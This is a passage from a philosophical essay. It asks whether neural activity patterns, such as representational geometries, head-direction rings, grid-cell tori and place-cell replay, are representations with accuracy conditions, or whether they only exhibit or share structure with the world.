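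### Only natural relations

According to Kob, Russell answered Newman by distinguishing relevant structural similarities from accidental ones. One way to draw the distinction is to count only *natural* relations, roughly those that a science would have some use for. "Fires faster than" is natural and "outranks" isn't, so the scrambled code is again not isomorphic.

This answers Newman, but it still allows too many isomorphisms. "Longer than" is a natural relation, and ten blades of grass of different lengths are isomorphic under it to any ten people of different heights. Goodman made a similar point about similarity in general, which he called an "imposter" and a "quack". In Poth's example, a foot and a desk are similar in their distance from the moon. Distance from the moon isn't unnatural, but it has nothing to do with why anyone would compare the two.

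Naturalness also fails to pick out one relation among patterns of firing. In the example with the lights, we measured the straight-line distance between patterns. Kriegeskorte and his colleagues used 1 − *r* instead. Applied to the same two neurons, their measure puts no distance between the first three patterns, because the first neuron fires faster than the second in all of them. The fourth pattern reverses that order, so it is the greatest possible distance from each of the others. The correlation with the positions of the lights then falls from 1 to about 0.45. Two neurons are an extreme case, but the choice of measure matters in real data too, and Kob admits that it isn't simple. Both measures are natural. If one of them is right for a particular brain, that is presumably because of how that brain works.

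### Only relations the system uses

This suggests counting only relations that affect what the brain does next, an idea Nicholas Shea has developed into a full theory of representation. That restriction would exclude the moon, and also the layout of V1 if moving the cells around changed nothing else.

Representational similarity analysis doesn't show by itself that the brain uses the geometry that the analysis measures. A dissimilarity matrix does give some information about what another part of the brain *could* use. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* (2021) explains that, with suitable corrections for noise, the full set of distances captures all the information available in any linear projection (any weighted sum of the responses). But information can be available to a later stage of processing without affecting it.

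There is some evidence of an effect. In *Human Object-Similarity Judgments Reflect and Transcend the Primate-IT Object Representation*, Mur, Meys and colleagues (2013) found that people tend to judge objects as similar if the objects produce similar patterns in human IT, and that IT explained these judgments better than early visual cortex did. Distances between patterns often track similarity judgments in senses besides vision too, according to *Mapping the structure of neural states associated with conscious experience*. Kob adds evidence from reaction times. People take longer to pick out a car hidden among houses than a face among houses, and the similarity of the brain's patterns for the categories predicts such differences. Individual differences in perceptual behavior also correlate with differences in neural geometry.

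This evidence is all correlational. If the same earlier processing produced both the geometry in IT and the judgments, the two would match even if nothing downstream depended on the geometry. Kob replies that later stages needn't read the geometry as a whole. Similar patterns tend to have similar effects, so the distances between patterns summarise something about how the brain works. That seems right, but the same is true of almost any mechanism in which similar causes have similar effects, including the thermometer.

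A matching geometry can also hide differences in what two systems respond to. *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* (Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues, 2022) shows this with two artificial systems that compare objects by two numerical features. If we plot each object as a point on a graph, one system treats objects as similar when their points are close together, and the other does so when their points lie in the same direction from the origin. The systems give opposite results for (1, 1) and (10, 10), which are in the same direction but far apart. Yet the two geometries were highly correlated on a made-up set of birds and bicycles, in which points that were close together also tended to lie in the same direction. On a set of dogs and aeroplanes, the correlation was low. If monkey and human IT differed in this way, a comparison using 92 pictures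 might not reveal it.

Dujmović and colleagues conclude that a geometry shouldn't be called a representation, because most psychologists and neuroscientists think of representation as a relation between inner states and things in the world. Kob doesn't go as far, but he avoids the term "representational geometry" and speaks of "neural pattern-similarity structure". He thinks a theory has to explain how these structures relate to, stand in for, and can misrepresent things outside the brain before we can call them representations. This caution is justified, because the analysis would give the same results whether the patterns it compares were true, false, or neither.

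It is less clear that Jacobson can claim the method for her side. Kriegeskorte's (2009) *Relating Population-Code Representations between Man, Monkey, and Computational Models* begins from the idea that patterns of activity represent "perceptual and cognitive content". He may only mean the things that people perceive and think about, but this would be an odd starting point for someone who thought that representations have no content.

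Even if experiments showed that the brain uses a shared geometry, the geometry might not be a representation. Shepard compared the fit between mind and world to the fit between a key and a lock. The heights of a key's notches match the lengths of the lock's pins, these relations are perfectly natural, and the key opens the door because of the match. But a key doesn't seem to represent its lock, and a key that won't turn is the wrong key rather than a false one. Someone who thinks that a used structure can be accurate or inaccurate has to explain how a brain's use of its geometry differs from the way a key works.

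## When a shared structure can be accurate or inaccurate

A map is useful for the same reason as a key: its structure matches something else. But unlike a key, a map that no longer matches its town also seems to be wrong about the town. Many philosophers think brains contain structures that work like maps, which they call *structural representations*. They think these structures exhibit something, as Jacobson says representations do, but also have accuracy conditions because of how the brain uses what they exhibit.

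### A bridge that isn't there

Suppose a town has a mill and a church on the west bank of a river, and a station and an inn on the east bank. The only bridge runs from the church to the station. One foggy night, a driver going from the mill to the inn follows a map that shows a second bridge directly between them, and she ends up in the river.

Let *f* be the function that takes each dot on the map to a place in the town. The map is right about two dots, *x* and *y*, when

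there is a line from *x* to *y* if and only if a road runs directly from *f*(*x*) to *f*(*y*)

Four places make six pairs:

| Pair | Direct road in the town | Line on the driver's map | Line on another map |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mill and church | yes | yes | yes |
| Church and station | yes | yes | yes |
| Station and inn | yes | yes | no |
| Mill and inn | no | yes | no |
| Mill and station | no | no | no |
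| Church and inn | no | no | no |

The driver's map is accurate for five of the six pairs, and she had her accident at the sixth. She could have driven safely from the church to the station with the same map. If the council later builds a bridge from the mill to the inn, the map will become accurate for that pair too, without being changed. So she had the accident because the map and the town differ where she relied on them to match, and neither explains it alone.

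The map exhibits a structure, since its lines connect its dots in a certain pattern. One of those lines, from the mill to the inn, makes the map wrong. The map couldn't be wrong in this way without exhibiting that structure, so exhibiting a structure and having accuracy conditions aren't alternatives here.

The other map also matches the town on five pairs out of six, but a driver who trusted it would only have stopped at the station and walked. An overall score therefore doesn't show how much trouble a map will cause its user. This map may not even contain a mistake. The missing line is a mistake if the mapmaker meant to draw every road, because it then means that no road runs from the station to the inn. If she drew only the roads she had surveyed, the missing line doesn't indicate whether there is a road.

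### Separating the target from the content

The driver's map is wrong only because she used it for a town with one bridge, and it would be perfectly accurate for a town with two. The distinction between a representation's content and its target is central to Robert Cummins's 1996 book *Representations, Targets, and Attitudes*. He thinks that a representation's structure determines its content, that its use on a given occasion determines its target, and that an error is a mismatch between the two.

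Suppose a chess program stores the current position in a certain part of its memory, and a fault puts the white queen on the wrong square in the stored position. The target is the real position, because that is what the program uses that part of memory to look up. The content is the slightly different position that the stored structure matches. If the target were whatever position the structure matched best, the program could never misrepresent the board.

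Unlike a match between similarities, Cummins's distinction gives us a reason to count a mismatch as an error and not just as a match with something else. But if structure alone determines content, the driver's map has the same content as a wiring diagram with the same pattern of connections. Cummins can accept this, because an error requires only that the target not be among the things the structure matches. Most of what we would ordinarily call the map's meaning, such as its being about roads, then comes from its use.

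O'Brien and Opie (2004), in *Notes towards a structuralist theory of mental representation*, focus on the match itself, requiring physical relations among the vehicles to preserve at least some of the relations among the things represented. This excludes invented relations such as "outranks", at least among the vehicles. In a later defence, O'Brien argues by elimination. The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce found that convention, causation and resemblance connect public representations with their objects. Brain states can't depend on conventions, since conventions need minds to adopt them. O'Brien also thinks that causation can't explain how an inner vehicle disposes an animal to behave appropriately towards an object, so only resemblance remains. But this argument works only if the list of options is complete, and it omits teleosemantics, which combines causation with biological function.

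### The job description challenge

William Ramsey, in *Representation Reconsidered* (2007), asked what a state has to do inside a system to function as a representation. We call a heart a pump because of what it does with blood, and Ramsey wants a similar account of why anyone should call a brain state a representation. He calls this the *job description challenge*. Piccinini (2022) points out in *Situated Neural Representations* that Ramsey separates this question from that of what the representation's content is, and criticizes many theorists for conflating the two or ignoring the first.

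Ramsey thinks mere detectors fail the challenge. A cell that fires when a bar appears, and so causes a movement, passes a cause along much as a gun's firing pin does, and nobody thinks a firing pin represents the trigger. But he thinks internal models meet the challenge. One of his examples uses toy cars that have to get through an S-shaped tunnel. One car has feelers that turn its wheels away from a wall when they touch it. Another has a rudder that slides along an S-shaped groove inside the car and turns the wheels as it goes. This car never needs to touch the walls, because the groove has the same shape as the tunnel, but it would crash in a tunnel with an extra bend.

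The groove seems to stand in for the tunnel, but a sceptic could say that it is only a part with a convenient shape, like a key. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski (2017), in *Structural representations*, try to define more precisely what it means for a system to exploit a similarity. They use James Woodward's theory of causation, on which, roughly, *X* causes *Y* if changing *X* alone would, in some circumstances, change *Y*. *X* is the degree of structural similarity between the vehicle and the target, and *Y* is how well the system performs. They imagine an experiment on a rat that has learned a maze. Its place cells tend to fire together if the places they respond to are close to each other in the maze. If the rat exploits this similarity, distorting the firing pattern should make it worse at finding food, roughly in proportion to the distortion.

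Gładziejewski and Miłkowski argue that the similarity between the rat's map and the maze is causally relevant, even if the experiment seems to change only the rat's brain. The brain's structure explains where the rat goes but not whether it succeeds. If someone also rebuilt the maze to fit the distorted map, the rat would behave differently and still find the food. The researchers also note that similarity helps only up to a point. A map with every detail takes too long to use, and a model that fits every accident of past experience makes poor predictions. So the most accurate map isn't always the most useful, and we can't define accuracy as whatever leads to success.

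This explains well why similarity matters, but a key also passes the test without representing its lock. If someone files down one of the key's notches, it opens the lock less well, and if a locksmith then adjusts the pins to fit, it works again. A structure therefore needs more than a causally important match to be a representation.

Nicholas Shea's account supplies a plausible candidate. *Understanding Structural Representations* (Artiga 2026) explains that Shea requires the relations between vehicles to make a difference to later processing or behavior. Before a rat sets off, its place cells sometimes fire in the order they would fire along a route. Shea supposes that the rat chooses the shortest route by choosing the shortest sequence. If so, some part of the rat's brain responds to a relation among the brain's own states, and the rat thereby deals with a relation among places. The key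 is different because the lock, which responds to the relations between the notches, is also what the key has to match.

Piccinini gives four conditions. On his definition, a structural representation is a system whose function includes

- having a partial homomorphism to its target,
- being activated by signals from the target,
- guiding behavior towards the target, and
- being able to guide that behavior when signals from the target aren't activating it.

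The second condition helps to determine what the target is. The fourth is *decoupling*, and it excludes the key, which works only inside the lock. These conditions concern what the system has the *function* of doing, so it can fail to meet them on some occasion and still be a representation. Piccinini thinks neural representations of this kind are correct to varying degrees rather than true or false. The content of one might be very roughly *cat on mat there now*, together with a forecast of what will happen next.

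A small change to the example suggests that decoupled use is what separates keys from maps. Suppose a locksmith has to replace a lock that was lost in a fire, and works out its pin lengths by measuring the surviving key. If the key is worn, she will cut the pins to the wrong lengths, and it would be natural to call the key an inaccurate guide to the old lock. The key has the same shape as when it was used only to open the lock, but she is now using it to find out about a lock that isn't there.

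### Checking one correspondence against another

Mamak and Miłkowski (2025), in *Meaning from matching*, reject decoupling as a general requirement, since a state that represents a cat still does so when the cat is in view. They instead require that the system can detect errors, which they think brains do by maintaining several correspondences at once and comparing them.

They define a correspondence between two ways of sorting things. Suppose that one sorts objects into kinds and the other sorts brain states into patterns. A function *f*^ takes each kind to a pattern, and a function *f*ᵛ takes each brain state back to an object. The correspondence is perfect if, for every kind *a* and every brain state *b*,

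*f*ᵛ(*b*) is of kind *a* if and only if *b* has the pattern *f*^(*a*)

So a state has the fly pattern exactly when the object that goes with it is a fly. Brains rarely meet this condition, so Mamak and Miłkowski also define a looser correspondence, in which things can belong to a kind to some degree and the condition has to hold only for some kinds and some states. This requirement is very weak, and the definition also presupposes that something has determined which object goes with which state.

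The account therefore depends largely on the comparison between correspondences. One of their examples is software that reads typed text and can guess an illegible letter from the rest of the word. Suppose a smudged letter looks like a *c*, but the word makes sense only with an *o*. This conflict gives the software a reason to revise its first reading, even though it can't compare that reading with what the typist meant. A brain could realistically discover its errors this way, since it can't step outside its own states to check them against the world either. But both sources could support the same wrong reading. As with the rat's reward signals, checking helps to explain why accuracy matters to the system, but it presupposes that there is already something for the system to be accurate about.

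### Dan's aeroplane and Jacobson's anger

Dan, one of Jacobson's readers, defended a simple version of this view in 2014, in the comments under *Anxiety about the internal*. His example was a toddler's blocky aeroplane, which is a less accurate model of a certain type of plane than a hobbyist's. Each model has a target and what Dan calls correspondence rules. Spatial relations in the model are supposed to mirror those in the plane, so a wing that is too short makes the model less accurate, but using wood doesn't. The accuracy needed depends on the context, and a toddler needs less than a hobbyist. Dan concluded that if vision can be more or less accurate in this way, then visual states have content "in a modern sense", and we may not need the Aristotelian notion.

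This argument is convincing but conditional. It shows that similarity gives accuracy conditions when combined with a target and correspondence rules, but it doesn't show that anything in the visual system has a target or rules. Dan recognized this, but he thought that biological function could provide both, and asked whether Jacobson would simply deny that vision has such rules.

She didn't answer that question directly. She objected that isomorphism is far more plentiful than truth, but Dan's conditions already deal with this, since one blade of grass doesn't have another as its target. She had also asked earlier whether we should call most of our perception false, given how much we fail to notice. The second map of the town suggests that we needn't. If someone watching a football match doesn't register the colour of the referee's socks, the viewer's visual state is wrong about the socks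 only if leaving them out means that there is nothing there. The correspondence rules also have to settle what an omission means.

Jacobson's best argument is about emotions. Suppose I seem to pick up someone's anger and feel somewhat angry myself, but the other person is really feeling strong desire. Jacobson thinks it would be a mistake to call my anger false or inaccurate, though the belief I may then form about what the other person is feeling can be false.

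She is right that "false anger" sounds wrong, but this may show very little, because "anger" names the vehicle, and we don't call vehicles false in other cases either. The driver's map was inaccurate, but we wouldn't call its ink false. Similarly, my anger could be real anger and still be an inaccurate simulation.

Dan made a similar point in his reply, asking whether it doesn't make sense to talk about the accuracy of an emotion if its function is to simulate someone else's emotion. Jacobson doesn't seem to have answered, but Dan had said he didn't really expect her to.

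His "if" matters, because not every caught emotion has this function. When one baby in a nursery starts crying and the others join in, their distress may just have spread, like a yawn. If the first baby was hungry and the second is frightened, the second baby's fear isn't an inaccurate copy, because it wasn't supposed to match anything. Jacobson's description fits this case well.

It fits less well if I use the feeling to anticipate what the other person will do. Suppose my caught anger makes me step back from someone who was about to embrace me. My reaction failed because my state differed from hers, just as the driver's trip failed because the map differed from the town. Jacobson could say that I must have believed she was angry, and that only this belief was false. But I might have stepped back before forming any belief, in which case only the simulation could have been mistaken. If people's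 brains do use caught emotions in this way, which is an empirical question, Dan is right about those emotions.

Jacobson also pointed out that philosophers who take basic sensory states to be copies, such as Locke and Hume, often deny that these states are true or false. This carries some weight as a historical point. But Hume reaches this conclusion by claiming that an altered copy represents something else, which means that an idea's content determines its target. Cummins's chess program shows why this fails as a general rule, since a program that followed it could never represent the queen as being on the wrong square.

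Her last point was that the copying model fits caught emotions and mirrored actions so well that anyone who wants a unified theory has a reason to extend it to perception. But if some caught emotions can be inaccurate, a unified theory might equally extend accuracy conditions to all states that work like them.

Representations can have accuracy conditions even if error lies in how a structure is used and not in the structure itself. Ramstead, Kirchhoff and Friston (2019), in *A tale of two densities*, reject the idea that the brain's statistical models are structural representations. They describe the view they oppose as holding that a map doesn't itself allow for error, and that only a system's use of it does. Cummins would largely agree about maps, since he thinks that a structure can be wrong only when something applies it to a target. But the sentence "It is raining here" is also neither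 true nor false until someone uses it at some time and place, and what the speaker then says can still be true. Similarly, if a rat's brain is using its map for this maze, then the map *as the rat is using it* can be inaccurate.

### Is graded accuracy enough?

Jacobson's original complaint was that similarity doesn't give "bivalent satisfaction conditions", conditions that a state either meets or fails to meet. Dan accepted that no point on the scale from the toddler's model to the hobbyist's separates falsehood from truth. So Jacobson could say that the structuralists have found something that comes in degrees rather than satisfaction.

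Degree of match isn't enough to make a structure accurate or inaccurate. A map and a town match each other equally well, but if the map shows a bridge that the town lacks, the map is wrong. If the same drawing were the council's building plan, the missing bridge would be a fault in the town, or at least unfinished work. So how a structure is used determines both what its target is and which of the two has to fit the other. This also allows for motor commands that share structure with the movements they are meant to produce and have conditions of fulfilment instead of accuracy.

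Once the use has settled these things, graded accuracy turns out to be closer to truth than either Dan or Jacobson suggests. The driver's map was right about five pairs of places out of six. That score is a degree, but it counts six conditions, each of which the town simply meets or fails to meet. Something similar works for quantities. Suppose that the map puts the church *m* = 3 kilometres from the inn, and the real distance is *d* = 3.1. A driver can tolerate an error of 10 per cent, so for her the map is right if

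|*d* − *m*| ≤ 0.1*m*

The difference is 0.1 and the limit is 0.3, so the map is right. An engineer ordering pipe may need the map to be within 1 per cent. Her limit is 0.03, so the same map is wrong for her.

A brain has no engineer to state a tolerance, but the animal's behavior may imply one. A rat that expects food at a certain spot will still find it if its map is off by the width of its nose, but not if the map is off by the width of a corridor. This tolerance would be vague, but a condition can exist without a sharp boundary. So accuracy in degrees is enough for satisfaction, provided that the system's use of the structure determines a target, correspondence rules and a direction of fit; otherwise the structure merely matches something.

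### Do simple detectors qualify?

If these conditions are easy to meet, structural representations may be no better than the detectors that Ramsey dismissed. Morgan (2013), in *Representations gone mental*, argues that detectors are structural representations, and that such structures occur even in plants. The metal strip in a thermostat, for example, bends as the temperature changes. Its possible shapes have the same order as the possible temperatures, and the thermostat seems to work because of this. Facchin (2021), in *Structural representations do not meet the job description challenge*, targets Gładziejewski's account, which he considers the most demanding available. It requires structural similarity, guidance of action, decoupling and error detection. Facchin argues that some detectors have all of these features. Since detectors only transmit causal influence, he concludes that structural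 representations do too.

Gładziejewski and Miłkowski reply that the order of the strip's shapes makes no difference. The thermostat would work just as well if the strip's shape at 33 degrees were closer to its shape at 17 degrees than to its shape at 34, as long as each shape set the furnace correctly for its own temperature. Artiga makes a similar point about crickets, which have cells that respond to the ultrasound of hunting bats. If such a cell normally fired 50 times as fast when on as when off, and a drug made that 100 times, the cricket would escape from bats as well as before, provided that the cell still switched on at the right moments. A map, by contrast, would be useless for measuring distances if someone moved its dots around at random and left their labels on.

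The reply is sound for a perfect thermostat, but real ones are imperfect. Suppose rust sometimes makes the strip settle into a neighbouring shape. An ordinary thermostat might then respond to 33 degrees as if it were 34, which hardly matters. The strange one might respond as if it were 17 and turn on the furnace during a heatwave. So the similarity affects how well a real thermostat works, and the strip may pass Gładziejewski and Miłkowski's causal test after all.

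They also reply that detectors and structural representations differ in what controls behavior. Someone who knows a city well can cross it by reacting to landmarks, turning left at the church and right at the second crossing. A stranger with satellite navigation also looks at the streets, but the device's map and calculations determine where she turns. Detectors are like the first person, because the world controls what they do from moment to moment. A structural representation is partly independent of its target, so a system can run it ahead to plan a trip or to consider one it will never make.

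This is a better way to draw the line, though it still doesn't exclude every simple system. Artiga mentions circadian rhythms, which can keep time for days without outside light. But a structuralist could accept that these rhythms are representations. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski themselves describe a system with no senses that copes with its environment only because its inner process resembles what is going on outside, and they count that process as a structural representation. A body clock in a dark room isn't very different, and it seems natural to say that a jet-lagged traveller's clock is wrong about the time.

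Artiga shows how much depends on what a theorist means by "using" a structure. He gives five definitions, each stricter than the one before:

| What the definition requires | A mechanism that meets it |
| --- | --- |
| The correspondence explains why each state occurs at the right time | The cricket's on–off cell |
| The system also relies on relations between states matching relations in the world | A bee's learned link between a colour and nectar |
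| Some component responds to the relation between the states | Cells for "yellow" and "round" that fire in step when one object is both, if later cells detect the timing |
| The system performs several mathematical operations on the states | An insect that compares a stored view of a feeding place with its current view, and moves so as to reduce the difference |
| The system can do this offline | A rat's place cells running through a route before it sets off |

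Artiga thinks that the first two definitions are too broad, but that in the stricter ones the added features may be what makes a state a representation. The rat's map is a clear case of representation because the rat can use it to deal with places it isn't in, and any state that can do this looks like a representation. Since crickets also have a structural correspondence, the correspondence may not be what makes the rat's map special. He also doubts that the added features belong together in nature, because a state can easily have some of them without the others.

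This is a serious problem for the view that using a shared structure makes something a paradigm case of representation, but much less of a problem for the claim that a used structure can be inaccurate. Artiga imagines a child who paints all the flowers in a garden pink, so that the local bees learn to look for nectar in pink things. When the paint disappears, the link between pink and nectar in the bees' brains no longer matches any lasting connection in the world, so they go hungry. This link is about as small as a structure can be, and it meets only the first two of the five definitions. But the bees fail for the same reason as the driver, so if her map is inaccurate because it doesn't match its target, the bees' link seems to be inaccurate too.

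## What recordings from the brain show

Gładziejewski and Miłkowski only imagined distorting a rat's map to see whether the rat would get lost. Neuroscientists have come close to doing it. They can record from hundreds of cells while an animal runs about or sleeps, and they can switch some of those cells on or off with light. For any pattern of activity they find, we can ask three questions:

- Does the activity have the same structure as its target?
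- Does the animal use that structure?
- Can the activity be wrong?

If neural states only exhibit things, the answer to the last question should always be no. If a used structure has accuracy conditions, activity that passes the second test should generally also pass the third.

### A ring of headings

A *head-direction cell* fires fastest when an animal's head points in one particular direction, wherever in the room the animal is. One cell may prefer north and another east. Suppose that two such cells fire at the rates

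*r*₁ = 10 + 10 cos θ and *r*₂ = 10 + 10 sin θ

where θ is the angle between the head and north. We can plot the two rates as a point on a graph. Because cos²θ + sin²θ = 1, the point always satisfies

(*r*₁ − 10)² + (*r*₂ − 10)² = 100

which describes a circle. As the animal turns around once, the point goes around the circle once. Real cells respond to a narrower range of headings, so it takes more than two of them, but the principle is the same.

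*Revealing neural correlates of behavior without behavioral measurements* reports such a ring in recordings from the thalamus and postsubiculum of foraging mice. The researchers reduced the population's activity to a few dimensions without using information about which way the mice were facing. They then tested the shape of the result and found a connected, one-dimensional structure with a single hole. *Local origin of excitatory–inhibitory tuning equivalence in a cortical network* shows that the order of the points matches the order of the headings. When the researchers in that study treated each state's position on the ring as the mouse's heading, each cell's preferences came out the same as with the real headings.

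The head-direction system therefore passes the first test about as well as anything in the brain could. But like the geometry of the four lights, the ring doesn't determine which state corresponds to which target. If θ is the heading, φ is the position on the ring and *c* is any constant, both φ = θ + *c* and φ = −θ + *c* keep neighbouring headings next to each other, although the second reverses their order around the ring.

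An experiment on rats helps with the other two tests. In 2017 William Butler, Jeffrey Taube and their colleagues used light to inhibit a pathway that feeds the head-direction system. The cells' preferred directions then became unstable in the dark. Rats trying to find their way home set off in wrong directions, and their errors were in the range expected from the cells' instability.

Suppose a rat's neural activity has drifted 40 degrees clockwise of its true heading. If the rat turns until its activity matches the direction of home, it will set off 40 degrees too far anticlockwise. To predict this, we have to compare its actual heading with the one that normally accompanies its activity. Someone who thinks the activity specifies a heading would call the difference an error. Jacobson could say that only the rat's walk went wrong, since the drifted state is as good an instance of the ring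 as any other, but she would still have to compare the state with a heading it does not match, which is most of what her opponents mean by error.

### The ring in sleep

The ring also appeared in the same mice during REM sleep, when people have their most vivid dreams. The head-direction system is cut off from the outside world during this stage, and its activity drifts around the ring as if the mouse were turning its head.

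The head-direction system still works together with other parts of the brain during sleep. *Precise coupling of the thalamic head-direction system to hippocampal ripples*, a study of 161 head-direction cells in mice, finds that during non-REM sleep the cells' signal is closely timed to ripples, which are brief bursts of activity in the hippocampus. *A cognitive process occurring during sleep revealed by rapid eye movements* reports that the direction of a sleeping mouse's rapid eye movements predicts which way the heading decoded from its cells is turning.

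The recordings from sleep fit Jacobson's view better than those from waking do. If a state on the ring meant that the mouse's head was now pointing north, a sleeping mouse would be wrong for much of its REM sleep, which is an odd thing to say when it isn't going anywhere. It seems more natural to say that patterns from waking life are recurring, as on her account of goals. However, the drift is awkward for the version of her view that relies on copying, because there is no current turn of the head for the activity to copy. Her opponents can also explain the sleeping mouse. On Matthen's account, an image in imagination isn't false when nothing matches it, because nobody has applied it to the here and now.

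Other cells also keep their structure in sleep, but it isn't always the structure of what they represent. A *grid cell* fires at many regularly spaced places across the floor. A group of grid cells with the same spacing is called a *module*. If a rat walks far enough in either of two directions, the module returns to the state it started in. A surface that closes up on itself in this way is a torus, the shape of a doughnut. *Toroidal topology of population activity in grid cells* reports a torus in five of six modules of rat grid cells during REM sleep, and in four of the six during slow-wave sleep. The researchers suggest that they may have recorded too few cells (72) in the module that had no torus in either kind of sleep.

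No floor is shaped like a doughnut, so each state of a module corresponds to many places. Suppose a rat is 100 centimetres along a track, and one of its modules repeats every 30 centimetres and another every 40. The rat is 10 centimetres into a cycle of the first and 20 into a cycle of the second. The first module would be in the same state at 10, 40 and 70 centimetres, but the combination doesn't recur for another 120 centimetres. Two modules together could therefore specify a position that neither specifies alone, just as we can tell the time from two clock hands that move in circles, although time doesn't. It is harder to say what the doughnut would be a sample of.

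### Routes and false locations

Each place cell has a *place field*, the part of an enclosure in which it normally fires. Closeness in space corresponds to the tendency of one cell's firing to bring about another's. The structure is therefore in how the cells affect each other, and the cells for two nearby places needn't be near each other in the brain.

Place cells sometimes fire in the order of a route while the animal is still. Neuroscientists call this *replay*, although the animal sometimes hasn't taken the route yet. In 2013 Brad Pfeiffer and David Foster recorded from place cells in rats that were searching for food in an open arena with 36 wells. Before a rat set off for a well it knew held food, its place cells tended to fire in a sequence that traced a path from its location to that well. These sequences predicted where the rat went next, even for new combinations of start and goal.

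When the cell for a distant well fires during replay, the rat isn't mistaken about where it is. If the same cell fired in the same way while the rat was running somewhere else, and the rat stopped there to look for the well, we would probably say it was lost. An exhibiting account explains what the two occasions have in common, since the cell realises the same pattern on both. But it doesn't explain why the firing is a mistake on only one of them. To explain that, we need to know whether the rat is using the firing to keep track of where it is or to work out where to go.

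*Left–right-alternating theta sweeps in entorhinal–hippocampal maps of space* (2025) reports that the position decoded from grid cells repeatedly sweeps away from the animal, alternating between left and right, and that a direction signal swings with it. The sweeps continue in darkness, in unfamiliar environments and in REM sleep. If these signals represented where the animal is and which way it is facing, they would be wrong several times a second in a healthy animal. They much more plausibly represent something else, such as the places around the animal. But the recordings alone don't establish this, and a theorist who could change what the signals are supposed to represent whenever the activity failed to match would never find an error.

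Replay predicts behavior, but this doesn't show that it causes the behavior. In 2020 Nick Robinson, Michael Häusser and their colleagues tested whether the activity of place cells affects what an animal does. They trained mice to run along a virtual corridor and lick for a reward at one spot. While a mouse was elsewhere in the corridor, they used light to activate a small number of the place cells that normally fired at the reward spot. The mice tended to lick as if they had reached it.

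The experiment doesn't establish that the mice had a false representation of where they were. Jacobson could say instead that the light produced an instance of the pattern that occurs at the reward, and that this pattern has the same effect wherever it occurs. The experiment doesn't even show that the mice used a map, since the cells might have become a trigger for licking, like a bell in a conditioning experiment. A stronger test would be to activate the cells for one place and see whether the animal then took the route that would lead from that place to its goal. A trigger for licking couldn't explain that, because the correct turn would depend on how the two places were related.

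### Observed or inferred?

Some philosophers think that experiments have already settled whether there are neural representations. Thomson and Piccinini (2018), in *Neural Representations Observed*, argue that neuroscientists routinely observe and manipulate them, and that they are therefore "as real as neurons, action potentials, or any other well-established entities". They don't rely on place cells, since they leave the representation of space out of their survey. For the senses, they give three criteria:

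1. The activity carries information about something outside the system.
2. Across some range, similar activity goes with similar things outside.
3. The system uses the activity to guide behavior.

One of their examples is MT, a part of the monkey's visual cortex in which nearly every cell responds most strongly to motion in a particular direction. If experimenters electrically stimulate a cluster of cells that respond most to upward motion, the monkey tends to respond as if things were moving upward. If they chemically inactivate the area, the monkey gets much worse at judging motion but no worse at other visual tasks.

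MT seems to meet all three criteria, but none of them involves error. Someone who thinks that MT activity only exhibits motion, or shares a pattern with it, could accept all three. Thomson and Piccinini introduce error through their definition of representation, which requires that the system have the *function* of producing states that carry the information. This definition is a version of teleosemantics, and recordings can't show whether it is true.

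Thomson and Piccinini's best example of activity that can be wrong comes from the blind spot, the part of the retina where the optic nerve leaves the eye and there are no receptors. Recordings from capuchin monkeys show that cells in the corresponding part of V1 don't respond to something entirely within the blind spot, but can respond to what surrounds it. These cells also keep the orderly layout of the rest of V1. Thomson and Piccinini call this activity the system's best estimate of what is there. If a bar crosses the blind spot and has a gap there, the estimate will presumably be wrong. The cells can't be copying the light from the gap, because the eye doesn't register it. Jacobson could say that they sample the ends of the bar, but that leaves out the natural explanation of why the brain fills in the middle.

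In *Representations are (still) theoretical posits*, Drayson (2025) denies that anyone has observed a representation in the sense that Thomson and Piccinini need. A brain scan measures changes in blood oxygen, from which researchers infer neural activity. An electrode in a single cell gives more direct access, but it detects a change in voltage. Researchers have to apply a theory of what representations are to classify that change as one. Drayson compares this with detecting that it has rained by looking at puddles.

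Drayson also considers the argument that we should believe in whatever we can manipulate. Ian Hacking said that physicists can be sure electrons exist because they can spray them at things. Bence Nanay has defended a similar argument for mental representations, but Drayson objects that in his examples the experimenters change the size or position of an object in front of someone, not anything in the person's brain. Stimulating a monkey's MT does change the brain directly, but a sceptic can accept that the cells exist and affect the monkey's choices without accepting that they have content.

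Drayson seems right about this, but her point is less damaging to Thomson and Piccinini than it may sound. She claims only that we should believe in neural representations if they belong to our best theory of the brain, not that there are none. We should judge the claim that neural states are samples the same way, because nobody can see through a microscope that one thing is a sample of another. Recordings can show that neural activity has a certain structure and certain effects, but concluding that it has accuracy conditions, or lacks them, requires an argument about what best explains the animal's successes and failures.

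### Is the ring ever in the brain?

Marco Facchin's *Neural Representations Unobserved* goes further, arguing that no neural activity anyone has recorded meets the conditions for a structural representation. He objects to single cells because they lack the right parts, not because they are too simple to respond to complicated things. If a cell's response to a bar were a structural representation, parts of the response would have to stand for parts of the bar, but no neuroscientist thinks that the first spike in a burst represents the bar's left end.

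Orderly maps in the cortex have parts, but he doubts that the brain uses their layout. He cites an experiment in which researchers connected infrared sensors to the touch area of rats' cortex, which has a map of the body. They connected the front sensor to the part of the map for the front of the body in some rats, and jumbled the connections in others. The rats with orderly connections learned to find infrared light faster, but all the rats eventually learned to do it.

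Thomson and Piccinini cite the same experiment in favour of representation, because rats that had learned to use the sensors became disoriented when someone scrambled the connections. The two results are compatible. The brain can learn to use almost any arrangement, but changing the arrangement after the brain has learned it misleads the rat. This is evidence against the idea that the cortex's layout is a sample of the body's layout, and it supports the idea that activity can be wrong by a standard that depends on how the animal has learned to use it.

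Facchin also argues that cells in these maps don't correspond one-to-one with anything. Place cells respond to odours, touch and the timing of events as well as to places. In the developing motor cortex, the number of sites that deal with more than one limb increases as control of movement improves. He accepts that a map can have a few such overlaps, such as a single dot for both Paris and Rome on a road map, but he doesn't accept that nearly every dot could be like this.

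The ring seems to avoid this problem, because each state of the whole population corresponds to one heading even if the individual cells are messy. But Facchin has a separate objection to spaces of possible states. The parts of a map all exist at once, whereas a population of cells can be in only one state at a time. When a mouse faces north, the population is at one point on the ring, and the other points are states it was in earlier or could be in later. Nicholas Shea and others allow a structural representation to be a collection of states. Facchin replies that a collection is an abstract object, which can't be a working part of a brain.

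This is a good objection to calling the ring itself a vehicle, but it matters less for whether the states on the ring can be wrong. A compass needle is only ever in one position, but that position can be wrong, and the direction it indicates depends on its place among the other positions. Facchin allows that individual states might get their content from a match between the whole set of states and a set of targets. He argues that such states wouldn't be structural representations, which doesn't show that they would lack accuracy conditions.

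### When is it the same pattern?

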